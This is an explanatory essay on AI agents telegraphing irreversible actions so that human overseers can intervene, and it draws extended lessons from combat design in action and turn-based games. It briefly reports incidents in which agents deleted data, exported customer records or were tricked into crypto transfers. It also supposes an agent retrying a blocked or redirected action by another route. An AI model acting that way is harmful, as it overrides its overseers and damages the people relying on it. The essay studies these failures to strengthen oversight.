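# Designing AI agents that telegraph their actions so that people can intervene in time

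## What it means for an AI agent to telegraph an action

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or sending messages. An agent telegraphs an action when it signals what it is about to do early enough for a person to intervene. This use of the word comes from boxing, where a fighter who draws back a fist too early telegraphs the punch. Video game designers deliberately make enemies telegraph their attacks to give the player a chance to dodge.

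Suppose a small company asks an agent to tidy up its cloud storage. The agent lists the company's volumes (virtual disks rented from a cloud provider), finds one whose name suggests it is a test copy, and prepares to delete it. But the name is out of date, and the volume now holds the company's live customer records.

The deletion begins as text written by the language model inside the agent. This text is a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and the details it needs, in this case a delete command and the volume's identifier. Ordinary software around the model reads the request and carries it out with whatever permissions the company has granted. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mistake that would often stay on the page in a chat window can, in live software, delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer. Tool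 calls also differ in how much they do at once. An agent that uses mouse clicks may need many steps to do what one typed command does, although even a single click can be dangerous if it confirms a deletion.

The overseer is the person, or sometimes another AI system, who can let an agent's action go ahead or stop it. In the example, the overseer is the engineer who set the task. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it afterwards with the means that remain, which depends on the circumstances as much as on the command. Deleting the volume sets the company back an afternoon if it keeps a separate backup, but the records are lost if the only backups are on that volume. Irreversible actions can also look minor. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 publicly reported incidents with AI systems. In one, an agent that was trying out a booking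 system removed another member from a waitlist and could not restore the place, although that member had never dealt with the agent.

A telegraph for the storage example could be one line on the engineer's screen: in sixty seconds the agent will delete this volume, 400 gigabytes, last written to eleven minutes ago. The response window is the time between the telegraph and the moment after which nobody can prevent the action, so here it lasts sixty seconds at most. (Other designs hold the action until the overseer says yes.)

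### Five steps inside the response window

The signal can save the records only if it appears where the engineer can see it. The engineer must then notice it, understand it and decide what to do, and the stop must take effect, all within the same sixty seconds. If the engineer takes forty seconds to look up from other work, ten to work out which volume the line refers to and five to decide, a stop command that takes ten seconds to reach the cloud provider arrives five seconds late.

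The chances of success multiply in a similar way. Write p₁ to p₅ for the probability that each step succeeds, given that the steps before it did. The probability of stopping the deletion is then

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

If each step has a 0.9 probability of success, the product is about 0.59. If the engineer notices only one signal in five and the other steps stay at 0.9, the product falls to 0.13, and perfectly clear wording would raise it only to 0.15. If any step never succeeds, the product is zero however good the rest are. These numbers are invented, but the probabilities multiply in the same way for any telegraph.

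The incidents Wang and colleagues examined include failures all along this chain. The counts need careful interpretation because they reflect what the press and the public reported, one incident can fall under several headings, and 453 of the 695 incidents involved systems with little autonomy, many of them chatbots.

Sometimes an agent gives no signal before it acts. In 38 incidents, users could not tell what the system was doing, had done or would do next. An attacker tricked one trading agent into queueing transfers, and nobody saw the queued instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet.

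People may not notice a signal even when it appears. Wang and colleagues count 152 incidents in which nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. Most of these concern finished work, such as a consultancy report with invented references, so they show that people miss mistakes but are only indirect evidence that people miss announcements. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, gives a more relevant, though hypothetical, case. A social media agent reports every draft and schedule change to its user, who then overlooks the one important notice, that a post will now go out during a sensitive industry event. Repeating a warning does not always work. In one of the real incidents, a Tesla driver who had used the Autopilot system for months had it engaged for 37 of the 41 minutes of his fatal trip. The car showed him seven warnings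 and sounded six more, yet he held the wheel for only 25 seconds of those 37 minutes.

An engineer who sees only a command and a string of letters and digits learns little about what is at stake. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early set of proposals from the AI company OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues call this lack of context a key challenge of asking people to approve actions. A plain-language summary helps, but it can pass on the agent's own error. "Deleting an unused test copy" is clear and sincere, but it would falsely reassure the engineer that the deletion is safe. The time of the last write is more useful because it does not depend on how the agent interprets the name.

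To decide well, the overseer also has to know better than the agent on the point in question. *Plover* (2026) presents a system that lets users steer a screen-operating agent by revising a visible plan, and its design assumes that users generally know the intended path well enough to correct the agent. The paper also warns that showing a plan may lead people to accept progress too readily when the system appears confident.

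In 42 incidents, somebody recognised the problem and tried to stop the system or hand the matter to a human, but did not regain control. At an Australian telecommunications firm, a bot kept sending field technicians out in error while staff were trying to halt it.

In a further 60 incidents, people could see that something was wrong but had no real opportunity to prevent it. Of these, 54 involved systems with high autonomy. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent works through a sequence of operations, so there could in principle be a chance to intervene, but in these incidents, some of which were database deletions, that chance had passed before anyone could use it. Telegraphing an action is meant to give people enough time to intervene, though the incidents cannot show that it would have worked. The same analysis describes how approval steps also fail, because the agent skips the step,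 the step is missing for the one operation that matters, or the reviewer starts approving requests without scrutiny.

### Logs, explanations and live views

Agents already produce a great deal of information about their work, and most of it does something other than warn.

A log records actions already taken, so it can help people find out what happened and repair the damage, but it comes too late to prevent it. At one financial firm, an agent for reconciling accounts exported 45,000 customer records after a request that looked like routine administration. The log entry appeared only after the data had left. Shavit and colleagues still recommend logs, because users can see far more actions in them than anyone could approve one by one. But they say that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse.

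An explanation gives reasons and may come at any time. After the deletion, the agent could fluently explain why the volume looked like a test copy, though Shavit and colleagues caution that a justification requested after the event is likely to be a confabulation. Before the deletion, an explanation can accompany a telegraph and make it easier to judge. An explanation alone is not a warning, because an engineer who reads that a volume seems unused does not learn that the agent will delete it within the minute.

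A live view shows the agent's work as it happens. Bansal and colleagues treat "what is the agent about to do?" and "what is it currently doing?" as separate design problems because the difference in timing suggests different solutions. When a deletion takes a single tool call, a live view shows the engineer a command that is already running. The distinction is less sharp for actions with many parts. If the agent removes two hundred files one after another, seeing the first few deletions warns the engineer about the rest. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) separates the display of an agent's current state from that of its reasoning and from that of its planned actions. According to the paper, though, people who know a task very well can often tell what comes next from the current state alone.

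Plans are the closest thing to telegraphs because they describe future actions, but a plan is usually less specific than the action itself and can become outdated. Bansal and colleagues describe a shopping agent whose user approves a sensible plan to compare prices. The agent then finds that some items are out of stock and that the cheapest shop will not ship until next month. In the storage example, the engineer might well approve "delete old test copies" in the morning without ever seeing the name of the volume. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) lists the "preview of next steps", meaning the immediate action, as a separate design choice from the overall plan and the review of past actions.

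### How people supervise agents in late 2026

The engineer in the example may not be at the screen. Agents now work unattended for hours, and one person can run several at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes this change in a widely used coding agent. Since August 2026, an automated check has reviewed each tool call in new sessions on several of the company's plans, replacing most permission prompts, which users had approved almost every time. Calls that the check classifies as safe go ahead. When it blocks one, the agent usually tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. The self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and deliver finished code changes by morning.

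When an agent telegraphs an action sixty seconds ahead at three in the morning, no person sees it. An automated overseer may, since it does not tire and can respond in time, but it too will work only if the signal shows what is at stake and the stop works. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems on which a business runs. Deleting the live volume is such a change, but the agent has classified it as something else, so a rule that relies on the agent's own classification would let the deletion go ahead without human review.

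Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, raise a more basic objection to supervising an agent action by action. They imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. If she reviews each item, she loses the benefit of delegating. If she reviews only overall patterns, she sees harm after it has built up. They propose doing more of the work before the agent starts. The person in charge sets rules, constraints and conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back, then inspects the results and revises the rules. This is a strong objection to telegraphing every action, but a much weaker one to telegraphing the occasional irreversible step, and Baum and colleagues treat advance rules and intervention during the run as complements. Still, people may miss harm that comes from many small actions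 even if the agent telegraphs each one, because each announcement may look harmless.

### Where the idea comes from, and whether anyone has tested it

Several older fields have worked on the same problem. Game designers make the start of an enemy's attack visible. Animators use a technique called anticipation, such as drawing a crouch before a jump, so that the audience is looking in the right place when the character leaves the ground. Roboticists shape the first part of a robot's movement so that bystanders can tell where it is heading. Researchers on warning systems study how people notice alarms, misread them and grow tired of them.

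Designers of software agents have independently arrived at something similar. *Designing For Agentic AI* (2026), from the web design publisher Smashing Magazine, describes an "Intent Preview", illustrated by a travel assistant that detects a cancelled flight, lists its proposed steps and waits for the traveller to choose. Some evidence suggests that users want this. In the study behind *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), almost all participants were dissatisfied when a general-purpose agent sent an email without showing it to them first. Participants who wanted no interruptions while the agent searched their files still wanted to confirm before it sent anything.

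As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given a software agent game-style telegraphs and measured whether overseers stop more harmful actions. The nearest precedent from games is *I See You!*, in which Rueben, Horrocks and colleagues collected the cues video games use to show players what a character can see. For instance, the ghosts in *Super Mario World* advance with open mouths only while Mario has his back to them. The paper turns these cues into a design framework for robots and other artificial agents. The framework is based on an analysis of existing games, and it covers what an agent perceives rather than what it will do next. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), a review, lists sight cues among the few proposals it found for making an agent's intent visible. It also cites a result that implicit communication can improve task outcomes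 while users understand less of what is going on, which should worry anyone who hopes to borrow subtle cues from games.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports the closest software test. Its browser agent asks for the user's input only when a model predicts that the user would want to step in. Four participants from an earlier round returned, worked through ten standard tasks and ten of their own choosing, and rated the new agent 36.8 per cent higher on average than the older one, which had let them intervene at any step. The evidence is weak because only four people took part and they tried one system after the other. The test also varied when the agent asked for input and did not include a telegraph like those in games. Because it measured satisfaction, it doesn't show whether an engineer who sees the deletion coming would stop it more often than one who does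 not.

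## How action games warn the player of an attack

In an action game, the player fights enemies in real time and has to see an attack coming, recognise it and press the right button before it lands. Software controls the enemies, so they don't need to draw back an arm before they strike. In their university lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Computer Games*, Laird and Jamin list a warning before each attack as one way to deliberately make computer opponents less effective. The warning can be a click, a quick animation or a shout of "Gotcha!", and they consider it particularly important when the enemy attacks from behind.

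Most of the evidence on these warnings comes from the experience of people who make games and watch others play them. In *Enemy design and enemy AI for melee combat systems*, Vossen (2015) compared nine games and interviewed eight professionals who had worked on such games. All nine gave some sign before an enemy attacked, and Vossen thinks the main reason is fairness. Interviews like these show what experienced designers do, but not how much a particular warning helps, because nobody compared the same fight with and without it.

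### One attack from start to finish

An idle enemy with a heavy axe circles the player, holding the axe low. The player can see it and is free to attack, retreat or heal, but the game may already have chosen the enemy's next attack. Signals and Light's *What IS an enemy attack?*, part of an essay series by a designer of big-budget action games, describes how an enemy first finds a target, gets permission to attack, selects an attack and moves into range. The player may notice the approach but not know which attack will follow.

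The wind-up is the part of an attack that the player can see before the attack can do damage. Designers also call it anticipation, startup or a tell. When an enemy heaves an axe over its shoulder, the player knows that an attack has begun and, if the pose is distinctive, which one. The player then has time to back away, block or dodge, or to risk trying to interrupt the attack by hitting the enemy first.

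The enemy may keep turning to follow the player until the commit point. After that, the attack can no longer change, so the axe will come down on a fixed spot and a player who steps off that spot is safe.

The damaging frames come next, the few pictures of the animation in which the axe hurts the player on contact. It is now too late to start a response, so the player depends on one already under way. The guide *combat design in video games* (2021), which reposts an article by the design site GD Keys, recommends making this part almost instant, even if it defies physics, so that the player can tell exactly when the blow will land. Its example is a demon in *Nioh* that strains to lift its axe and then swings it much faster than anyone could move such a weight.

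Some attacks have several hits. The gap between them may contain another wind-up pose or be so short that the player has hardly any time to respond. The demon in *Nioh* follows its horizontal swing with a vertical one but does not turn to aim it. A player who dodged the first swing can therefore hit back during the second, while a player who was too slow may be hit by both.

During recovery, the enemy regains its balance or pulls the axe out of the ground, and the player can strike back, heal or change tactics. The enemy then returns to idle. A player who tries to land one hit too many will still be swinging when the next wind-up starts.

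An overseer of an AI agent has fewer options than this player. The player can dodge and let the axe hit the floor, but the overseer usually has to stop the agent before it acts, much like interrupting the enemy during its wind-up. If the agent is about to delete a database, for example, the overseer can safely let it proceed only if somebody has time to copy the database first.

### How long the wind-up lasts

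At 60 frames per second, one frame lasts about 16.7 milliseconds and a 30-frame wind-up lasts 500. To find the shortest fair wind-up, the formula in *combat design in video games* adds the player's reaction time to the time the player's defence takes to work. Anything beyond that is a buffer, which designers lengthen or shorten to set the difficulty. The article's rule of thumb for reaction time is 250 milliseconds. If a dodge takes six frames, or 100 milliseconds, to become effective, the buffer is

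500 − 250 − 100 = 150 ms.

The player can hesitate for up to 150 milliseconds, or nine frames, and still escape. Designers find the right length for this buffer by watching people play and adjusting the attack, since there is no theory for calculating it.

Input lag, the delay between pressing a button and the game's response, uses up part of the buffer. It is below 100 milliseconds in responsive games such as *Hollow Knight* and averages 160 in *Grand Theft Auto IV*, according to the same article. In the example, a lag of 80 milliseconds would leave a buffer of 70. A lag of 160 would leave the player 10 milliseconds short, so someone with ordinary reactions would take the hit despite pressing the button at once.

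A dodge can also come too early. *Combat System Design for Action Games* (Sun and Zagal, 2026) describes "invincible frames", a short period within a dodge or similar move when attacks do no damage. Suppose the dodge in the example protects the player for 12 frames once it takes effect, the axe does damage on frames 30 to 32, and there is no input lag. Pressing the button on any frame from 15 to 24 works. A player who presses on frame 10 is protected from frame 16 to frame 27 and is vulnerable again when the axe arrives.

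A wind-up can give less warning than its full length suggests. *On Reaction Times*, a guide to the fighting game *Killer Instinct*, puts the average reaction to a single expected signal at 265 milliseconds, or about 16 frames. If an attack has a 30-frame wind-up but hardly moves for the first 20, the remaining ten are too few for anyone to react. One character's overhead sword attack takes 19 frames, but the sword goes up within the first few, so players can sometimes block it on sight. Another character's 15-frame slash has no obvious pose until it has almost landed, so players have to guess that it is coming.

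Players may also need more warning when the opponent has several possible attacks. The guide describes an unblockable attack with a 27-frame wind-up. Players easily jump over it when the opponent is far away and has no other real threat, but 27 frames may not be enough close up, where several attacks are possible. Players who concentrate on one attack may also flinch at another that looks like it.

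Designers set the length of each phase of an attack to control what a player can do. The boss Hornet in the action game *Hollow Knight* has four attacks. The GD Keys article gives detailed timings for three of them in frames, at 30 frames per second, which convert as follows.

| Hornet's attack | Wind-up | Attack | Recovery | What the player has time to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash along the ground | 500 ms | 333 ms | 333 ms | Jump clear; only a skilled player can hit back |
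| Thrown weapon, out and back | 667 ms | 1,167 ms | 333 ms | Jump in and land up to two hits during the attack |
| Lasso around her body | 667 ms | 1,000 ms | almost 1,000 ms | Back away and heal, which takes 1,500 ms |

Her fourth attack, a dive aimed at the player's exact position, has a very long wind-up because it is so dangerous. These timings show careful design, but they come from one writer's analysis of a well-liked boss and are not evidence that players would do worse if the dash had a 400-millisecond wind-up.

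*Designing for Response Tasks* (Kamawar-MacLeod and Teather, 2025) reports one of the few controlled experiments on such questions. In each of 1,440 trials, 25 people had to press a button while a moving marker was inside a target zone, a task common in fishing and cooking minigames. The marker took one, two or four seconds to complete a cycle, and the zone filled a quarter, an eighth or a sixteenth of the marker's path, so the time available to press ranged from about 63 milliseconds to one second.

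Participants pressed at the right time in 79 per cent of trials. Accuracy fell when the marker moved faster or the zone was smaller, and the size of the zone mattered more at higher speeds. People were less accurate with a pulsating ring than with the straight or circular meters, and they responded fastest to the straight meters. But when five other participants ranked the displays, four called the circular meter the easiest, so designers who only ask people which warning they prefer could choose a slower one.

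The experiment supports the idea that the time available and the form of a signal both affect success. But the participants, all healthy young adults in higher education, knew which button to press and did not have to identify an attack. Kamawar-MacLeod and Teather also cite two experiments that come closer to testing a wind-up. Lee and colleagues varied how long people could watch a moving target before it arrived, and found that the effect of viewing time depended on the target's speed. Miller and colleagues showed a visual warning before a signal. The warning made people respond faster when the signal required a response, but it also made them respond more often when it did not. If people overseeing agents reacted the same way, an early warning might lead them to stop more harmful actions but also more good ones.

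### Making attacks easy to tell apart

A player who sees a wind-up still has to choose the right defence. *Combat design in video games* recommends giving each of an enemy's attacks a drastically different pose, because players miss subtle differences mid-fight. Changing the whole outline of the body works well even for a small character with few features, such as Hornet. *Cuphead* makes attacks similarly clear with the exaggerated movements of 1930s cartoons.

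Sound and light can reinforce the pose. Rahni Tucker, the combat designer of *DmC: Devil May Cry*, told Vossen that an enemy in that game strikes a preparatory pose, its weapon glints, a sound plays, and the enemy makes a second small preparatory movement before it swings. The team wanted players to be able to dodge every attack. *Batman: Arkham City* flashes an icon above an enemy that is about to strike. *Ninja Gaiden 2*, a much harder game, gives players little more than the enemy's movement towards them, which is hard to spot when enemies run around constantly.

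The pose should also suggest what will follow, as a raised axe suggests a downward chop. The GD Keys article proposes testing this by recording people the first time they meet an enemy. They may still take the hit, but they should have seen it coming and started to respond. This test is especially relevant to AI agents. A player may fight the same boss dozens of times and learn its habits, but an engineer may see only one dangerous deletion in a year and so has to understand the warning without practice.

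Once players have learned a cue, its meaning has to stay the same. A designer of *Death's Gambit*, writing for Game Developer in 2022, gives the example of a hammer that glows red when its attack cannot be blocked. Every hammer that glows red should then be unblockable, whatever its size or shape. Players apply what they learn from one enemy to the next, so a single exception could make them doubt the cue everywhere else. The damage should also match how dangerous the attack looks, because players accept being killed by a meteor more readily than by something that seems minor.

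Stronger attacks usually have more obvious warnings, and often longer ones, because a player who misses the warning may lose the fight rather than just a little health. The obvious warning also makes a severe punishment feel fair, because the player had a real chance to avoid it.

*Sekiro* divides the warning into two parts. Before certain special attacks, which the player has to answer with a specific move, the game plays a sound and shows the Japanese character for "danger". The symbol is the same for all of these attacks, so it does not show which response is right. For that, the player has to look at the enemy's body:

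- A thrusting pose calls for a special counter-attack called the mikiri counter.
- Open hands mean a grab, which the player should sidestep.
- A weapon drawn back means a low sweep, which the player should jump over.

The poses are reliable. An open hand, for example, never turns into a sweep. FromSoftware, the studio behind the game, probably realised that players could take in only so much before every attack began to look the same, according to the designer of *Death's Gambit*. The symbol signals when players should look closely, though the attacks remain hard to counter.

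An agent's interface could borrow this arrangement by using one alarm for all irreversible actions and showing the details needed to judge each one, such as a storage volume's name and when it was last written to. This suggestion is an inference from games. It would have the same weakness as the symbol in *Sekiro*, because an overseer who saw only the alarm would know to pay attention but not what to do.

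A clear pose helps less if the attack can still change direction. Hornet's dive targets where the player is standing when the dive begins, and she does not correct her course on the way down. If an enemy instead keeps turning until the last moment, a player who steps aside early gains nothing. Suppose the axe has a 500-millisecond wind-up but the enemy fixes its aim only after 400. A player who waits until then has 100 milliseconds to dodge, which is less than an ordinary reaction time.

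Some players object when enemies keep adjusting their aim during an attack. In *Enemies Attack Patterns*, a forum discussion about *No Rest for the Wicked*, one player asks for a "point of no return" at which an enemy must commit to a target position. But a fully locked aim can make fights too easy. The developer of *Citizen Pain*, a first-person action game, lets enemies turn slightly during an attack because players could otherwise avoid it by walking behind them. The enemies do not adjust for distance, so stepping back still works. This is a reasonable compromise in a game, where some uncertainty is part of the challenge. An agent's overseer gains nothing from that uncertainty and needs the agent to do what it announced.

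### Why enemies take turns

Even good warnings fail if too many appear at once. In most of the games Vossen examined, the player faces an attack every two to three seconds on average, and enemies avoid attacking at the same time or in quick succession. Alex Sulman, who worked on *God of War III*, said the aim was to prevent the chaos of everyone attacking at once. Waiting enemies taunt the player, cheer or change position so that they still seem to be taking part.

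Michael Dawe's "Beyond the Kung-Fu Circle", a chapter in the first volume of *Game AI Pro* (2013), describes a way to organise enemies' turns to attack. Software called a stage manager decides which enemies may approach the player and which may attack. Packt's *Building a fighting circle*, a programming recipe based on the same approach, traces it to the role-playing game *Kingdoms of Amalur: Reckoning*.

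The system sets two limits. Each enemy has a grid weight, which is the amount of the player's grid capacity it uses when it takes a place in an imaginary circle around the player. The combined weight of the enemies in the circle must stay below that capacity. Each attack also has a weight, and the combined weight of all attacks under way must stay below the player's attack capacity.

Suppose the player has a grid capacity of 12, a troll weighs 7 and a soldier weighs 3. The troll and one soldier can approach together because they weigh 10, but a second soldier would raise the total to 13 and has to wait outside. If the attack capacity is 10, the troll can make a charge that weighs 6 while the soldier makes a cut that weighs 3. Another cut would bring the total to 12, so it has to wait until one of the attacks ends. (These numbers are invented.)

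Weights let designers allow several minor threats or one serious one at a time, whereas a limit of two attackers would count two trolls the same as two soldiers. The separate limit on approaching also keeps the player's view clear. Tucker told Vossen that players crowded by enemies "can't see what you are doing".

Many studios use a similar system called attack tickets. In the version Signals and Light describes, if five tickets are available for attacking a player, enemies can make five attacks at once that use one ticket each, or one attack that uses all five. An enemy normally takes its tickets when it chooses an attack, even if it still has to run into range, and returns them when it finishes or is interrupted. Designers can require more tickets for an attack from behind, where the player is less likely to see the wind-up.

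Some games prevent enemies from attacking while they are off the screen. Others allow these attacks but show the player an arrow pointing towards the threat. In a later essay on the direction of attacks, Signals and Light points out that the arrow does not show what kind of attack is coming or how far away the attacker is. The player has to turn the camera to find out, which takes time and means looking away from other enemies. A phone notification that an agent "needs attention" would put the agent's overseer in much the same position.

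A fight's difficulty depends on how much the attackers' moves differ, as well as on how many attackers there are. In the Game Developer article, the *Death's Gambit* designer compares two ways of making a fight harder. Players facing a second copy of a boss can apply what they have already learned, because both copies have the same moves. If a different boss joins in instead, they have to follow two sets of patterns at once. The designer blames this for the notorious difficulty of Ornstein and Smough, a pair of bosses in *Dark Souls*.

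*Aztez* shows that simultaneous attacks can work. Its designer, Ben Ruiz, sorted attacks into categories that each strike a different area, and enemies never use two attacks from the same category at once. Players also have strong parries and counter-attacks, and Ruiz said that players who master them want enemies to attack often. *The Last of Us* instead lets its infected enemies swarm the player to encourage caution.

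A similar system could limit how many serious actions a person supervising several agents must decide on at one time. The rest would wait, as enemies outside the circle do. Unlike making enemies wait in a game, delaying an agent may hold up useful work. It is still a conjecture that the limit would help overseers.

### Elden Ring's delayed attacks

FromSoftware's *Elden Ring* (2022) became known for a different problem, in which the player sees the warning and recognises the attack but cannot tell when it will land. The news report *Elden Ring’s delayed attacks pummel players and become a meme* (Mosier, 2022) describes a downward slash by the boss Margit. Sometimes Margit raises the sword and brings it down immediately, and sometimes he holds it in the air while following the player, then hits anyone who panics and rolls too soon.

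The dodge from the earlier example shows why this works so well. With a 30-frame wind-up, a player who presses the button on frame 20 is protected from frame 26 to frame 37, which covers the blow on frames 30 to 32. If the enemy holds its pose for 20 more frames, the blow arrives on frame 50, when the same player has been vulnerable again for about a fifth of a second. The longer wind-up gives more warning, but the response that players have learned no longer works.

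Earlier FromSoftware games also had delayed attacks, but *Elden Ring* has considerably more. Players complained about them on social media, often through jokes. One player described an enemy's pattern as a quick count from 1 to 12, then a long row of dashes, then 13. Others drew a row of dashes with no number after it, because the boss Margit sometimes prepares an attack and never carries it out. These posts show that the delays frustrated many players, but not how many, or whether those players would have enjoyed the game more without them.

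The *Death's Gambit* article has the best argument for changing an attack's timing, although it does not discuss Margit's slash. With practice, players group a pattern and its countermeasure into a single unit that they can handle almost without thinking. They become bored if they work out patterns faster than the game introduces new ones. Designers can make a familiar attack demanding again by changing its timing, without hiding the pose or inventing a new one.

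But the article also advises designers to hold back the change until players have learned part of the fight, usually until a later phase. Margit, one of the first major bosses most players meet, uses both timings early in the fight, so many players encounter the unusual timing while they are still learning the normal one. Sun and Zagal also argue that in slower games that punish mistakes heavily, players need stable expectations about what a visual pattern will lead to.

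A delayed attack would be less of a problem for an agent's overseer than for a player, because a stop command, unlike a player's defensive move, does not wear off after a fifth of a second. False warnings may be the greater danger. If an agent often announced a deletion and then abandoned it, its overseer could learn to wait and see, even when the deletion was real.

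## How turn-based games show the enemy's next move

In a turn-based game, nothing happens while the player is thinking, so a warning can give far more detail than a raised axe does. *Into the Breach* (2018) and *Slay the Spire* (2019), for example, have an intent display, which shows what each enemy will do next.

### The order of play in Into the Breach

In *Into the Breach*, the player commands three mechs, which are giant robots with human pilots, to defend cities against giant insects called the Vek. Each battle takes place on an eight-by-eight board and lasts a fixed number of turns. The aim is to protect the buildings until the turns run out, which the player can sometimes do without killing any Vek. The buildings support a power grid that has at most seven points. The grid loses a point whenever a building falls, and the game ends when it reaches zero.

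At the start of a turn in *Into the Breach*, the enemies, called the Vek, move into position and prepare their attacks. The game marks on the board where each attack will land and how much damage it will do. The player then moves the mechs and uses their weapons, with no time limit. When the player presses End Turn, the Vek carry out their attacks. Rock Paper Shotgun's preview of the game describes the enemy as "entirely predictable", because attacks never miss at random and the player can work out the result of a move before making it.

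Suppose the board's columns are lettered and its rows are numbered from the top. A building stands on D4. A Vek with three health points stands just below it on D5 and is about to strike upwards. A second Vek stands on E4. One of the mechs has a punch that does two points of damage and pushes its target one square.

A single punch would not kill the attacker, and the player has only three mechs to deal with every threat on the board. So the player moves the mech to C5, on the attacker's left, and punches the attacker to the right. The attacker loses two health points and lands on E5. It still aims upwards, but the square above it is now E4. When the player ends the turn, the attacker hits the second Vek and the building survives.

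The positions here are invented, but the tactic comes from PC Gamer's *Everything you need to know about Into the Breach* (2017), which describes an earlier version of the game where the punch pushed its target two squares. The player can also drag a Vek into water or into a corner where its attack hits nothing, or move a mech into the line of fire. The damage to the mech matters little because the game repairs every mech after the battle, whereas a lost building is gone for good. The designers considered charging players for repairs, according to Game Developer's *Reimagining failure in strategy game design in Into the Breach*, but the charge made players reluctant to use their mechs as shields.

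### Redirecting an action instead of cancelling it

The punch doesn't kill the attacker or stop the attack, but it prevents the harm. An AI agent's overseer can sometimes do the same. Suppose the agent is about to delete a storage volume that it has mistaken for an old test copy. If the engineer can only approve or reject the deletion, rejecting it saves the customer records, but the company keeps paying for the real test copies. With more options, the engineer could point the deletion at the right volume, or copy the data somewhere safe before letting the agent continue.

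Redirecting is especially useful when the overseer is unsure. An engineer who does not know whether the volume is in use has no good way to choose between approving and refusing its deletion, but can tell the agent to disconnect the volume and keep it for thirty days. If the volume turns out to hold live records, the company's service fails at once and somebody reconnects the volume. If nobody misses it, the agent deletes it when the thirty days are up. A short outage still does harm, but the company can recover from it.

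The game is an imperfect comparison here because a Vek does not react when the player moves it. An agent may notice that its delete command disconnected the volume instead, treat this as an error and try to delete the volume another way. Claude Code usually responds in a similar way when its automated check blocks a call. The agent therefore needs to know that the overseer changed the action on purpose, and why.

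The new action can also do harm. *How Subset Games made the jump from FTL to Into the Breach* (Harris, 2018) presents highlights from a live interview in which one host played the game. Another host saw that the player was about to punch a Vek into a building and wanted to scream "No, stop!" An overseer who edits a command in a hurry could make a similar mistake, so the software should show what the edited command will do before running it.

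*Plover* already lets users redirect an agent by revising its plan on the screen. It is an open question whether overseers prevent more harm when they can redirect single actions than when they can only stop them. Redirecting an action takes more thought than rejecting it, so redirection probably suits actions that can wait.

### How the designers made the display readable

Jay Ma and Matthew Davis, who designed *Into the Breach* as Subset Games, spent half of its four years of development on the interface. They describe the work in an interview with Wiltshire, *Into the Breach's interface was a nightmare to make*. Most of the difficulty came from showing several attacks at once.

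In an early version, units could attack any square within three steps, a common rule in tactics games. That range covers 24 squares in a diamond around each unit, so the ranges of three enemies add up to 72 squares on a board of 64. The game marked the threatened squares with hatched lines, which made the board very hard to read. Ma and Davis could follow it because they knew what every enemy did, but as soon as they handed the game to other people, they saw that it had to show much more clearly who was attacking what.

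They cut the attacks down to three kinds and gave each its own line:

- An arrow marks a melee attack, which hits the next square.
- A dotted line marks a projectile, which flies straight and hits the first thing in its way.
- A looping line marks artillery, which flies over obstacles and can hit any square in a straight line from the attacker.

The designers changed or removed weapons that did not fit these rules. They removed attacks that covered a star or a triangle of squares, which Ma had enjoyed, because Davis did not want players to have to rotate shapes in their heads. Another weapon fired a boulder like a projectile, but the player could aim it at any square along its path. If it hit an enemy, it also dropped a boulder in front of that enemy. Davis liked the choices this created, but it was hard to explain, so the weapon works as ordinary artillery in the finished game. Pushes move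 a unit only one square, even on ice.

Adding information sometimes made the display worse. Whenever a tester missed something, the designers added an icon, until the game was "just an icon mess" about a year and a half before the interview. They responded by simplifying the game itself, and Ma said "we would sacrifice cool ideas for the sake of clarity every time". For example, they tried to allow only one effect on each square, because the board had no room to show a mine and a pool of acid in the same place.

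Testers also read three-sentence explanations of a weapon and still did not understand it. Pictures helped little at first, because they showed a generic unit that testers could not relate to their own situation. The finished game plays a short animation of the player's own unit using the weapon. Ma considers this the developers' most important decision about the explanations.

Much of this process would also work for a screen that shows what several agents are about to do. Each announcement should make clear which agent will act and on what, and people who did not build the display should judge it. In the interview Harris wrote up, Ma said the pair showed the game to friends and visitors mainly to find out what those people did not understand. A company could show an announcement to an engineer who has never used the agent and ask what is about to happen and what the company could lose.

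The evidence that the finished display works is indirect. Wawro (2018), in *Into the Breach dev on UI design*, cites the game's excellent reviews as a sign that giving up ideas for clarity was worthwhile. But the reviewers were judging the game's overall quality, and their praise does not show how many more attacks the clearer lines helped players prevent. Ma himself thinks the interface "could be way better".

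### Slay the Spire's intent display

In *Slay the Spire*, by the studio Mega Crit, the player climbs a tower and fights its monsters with cards. Each turn, the player draws a new hand and gets three energy points for playing cards. Some cards do damage, and others block damage until the enemies have acted. A player who runs out of health starts again from the bottom of the tower.

The first version hid the enemies' plans, as most turn-based role-playing games do. Testers had plenty of cards but could not tell when to use them. Mega Crit then added a "Next Turn" display, in which the player selected an enemy to see what it would do. This helped but worked poorly in fights with several enemies. Its replacement, "Intents", puts an icon for the next move above each enemy, so the player can see every enemy's move at once.

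At first, the attack icons used different weapons to show ranges of damage instead of giving exact numbers, because Anthony Giovannetti, one of the two lead developers, worried that too many numbers would put people off. But in testing, players found the game more engaging with the numbers. They no longer had to memorise what each weapon meant, and they could use new strategies.

Exact numbers help the player decide how much to block. Suppose an enemy is about to do 12 points of damage, and the player has several cards that each use one energy point. Some block five points of damage and others attack. Playing three blocks prevents all the damage. Playing two lets two points through but leaves enough energy for an attack, which may be the better choice. If the icon showed only a range of, say, 10 to 14, the player would have to guess whether two blocks would stop everything or let up to four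 points through. Similarly, an engineer would have to guess how much data an agent was about to delete if the notice said "large volume" instead of giving the size.

The sequel, *Slay the Spire II*, available in an unfinished version since March 2026, uses a revised set of icons. Untapped.gg's *How to Read Enemy Intent in Slay the Spire 2* lists them, and the table gives some examples.

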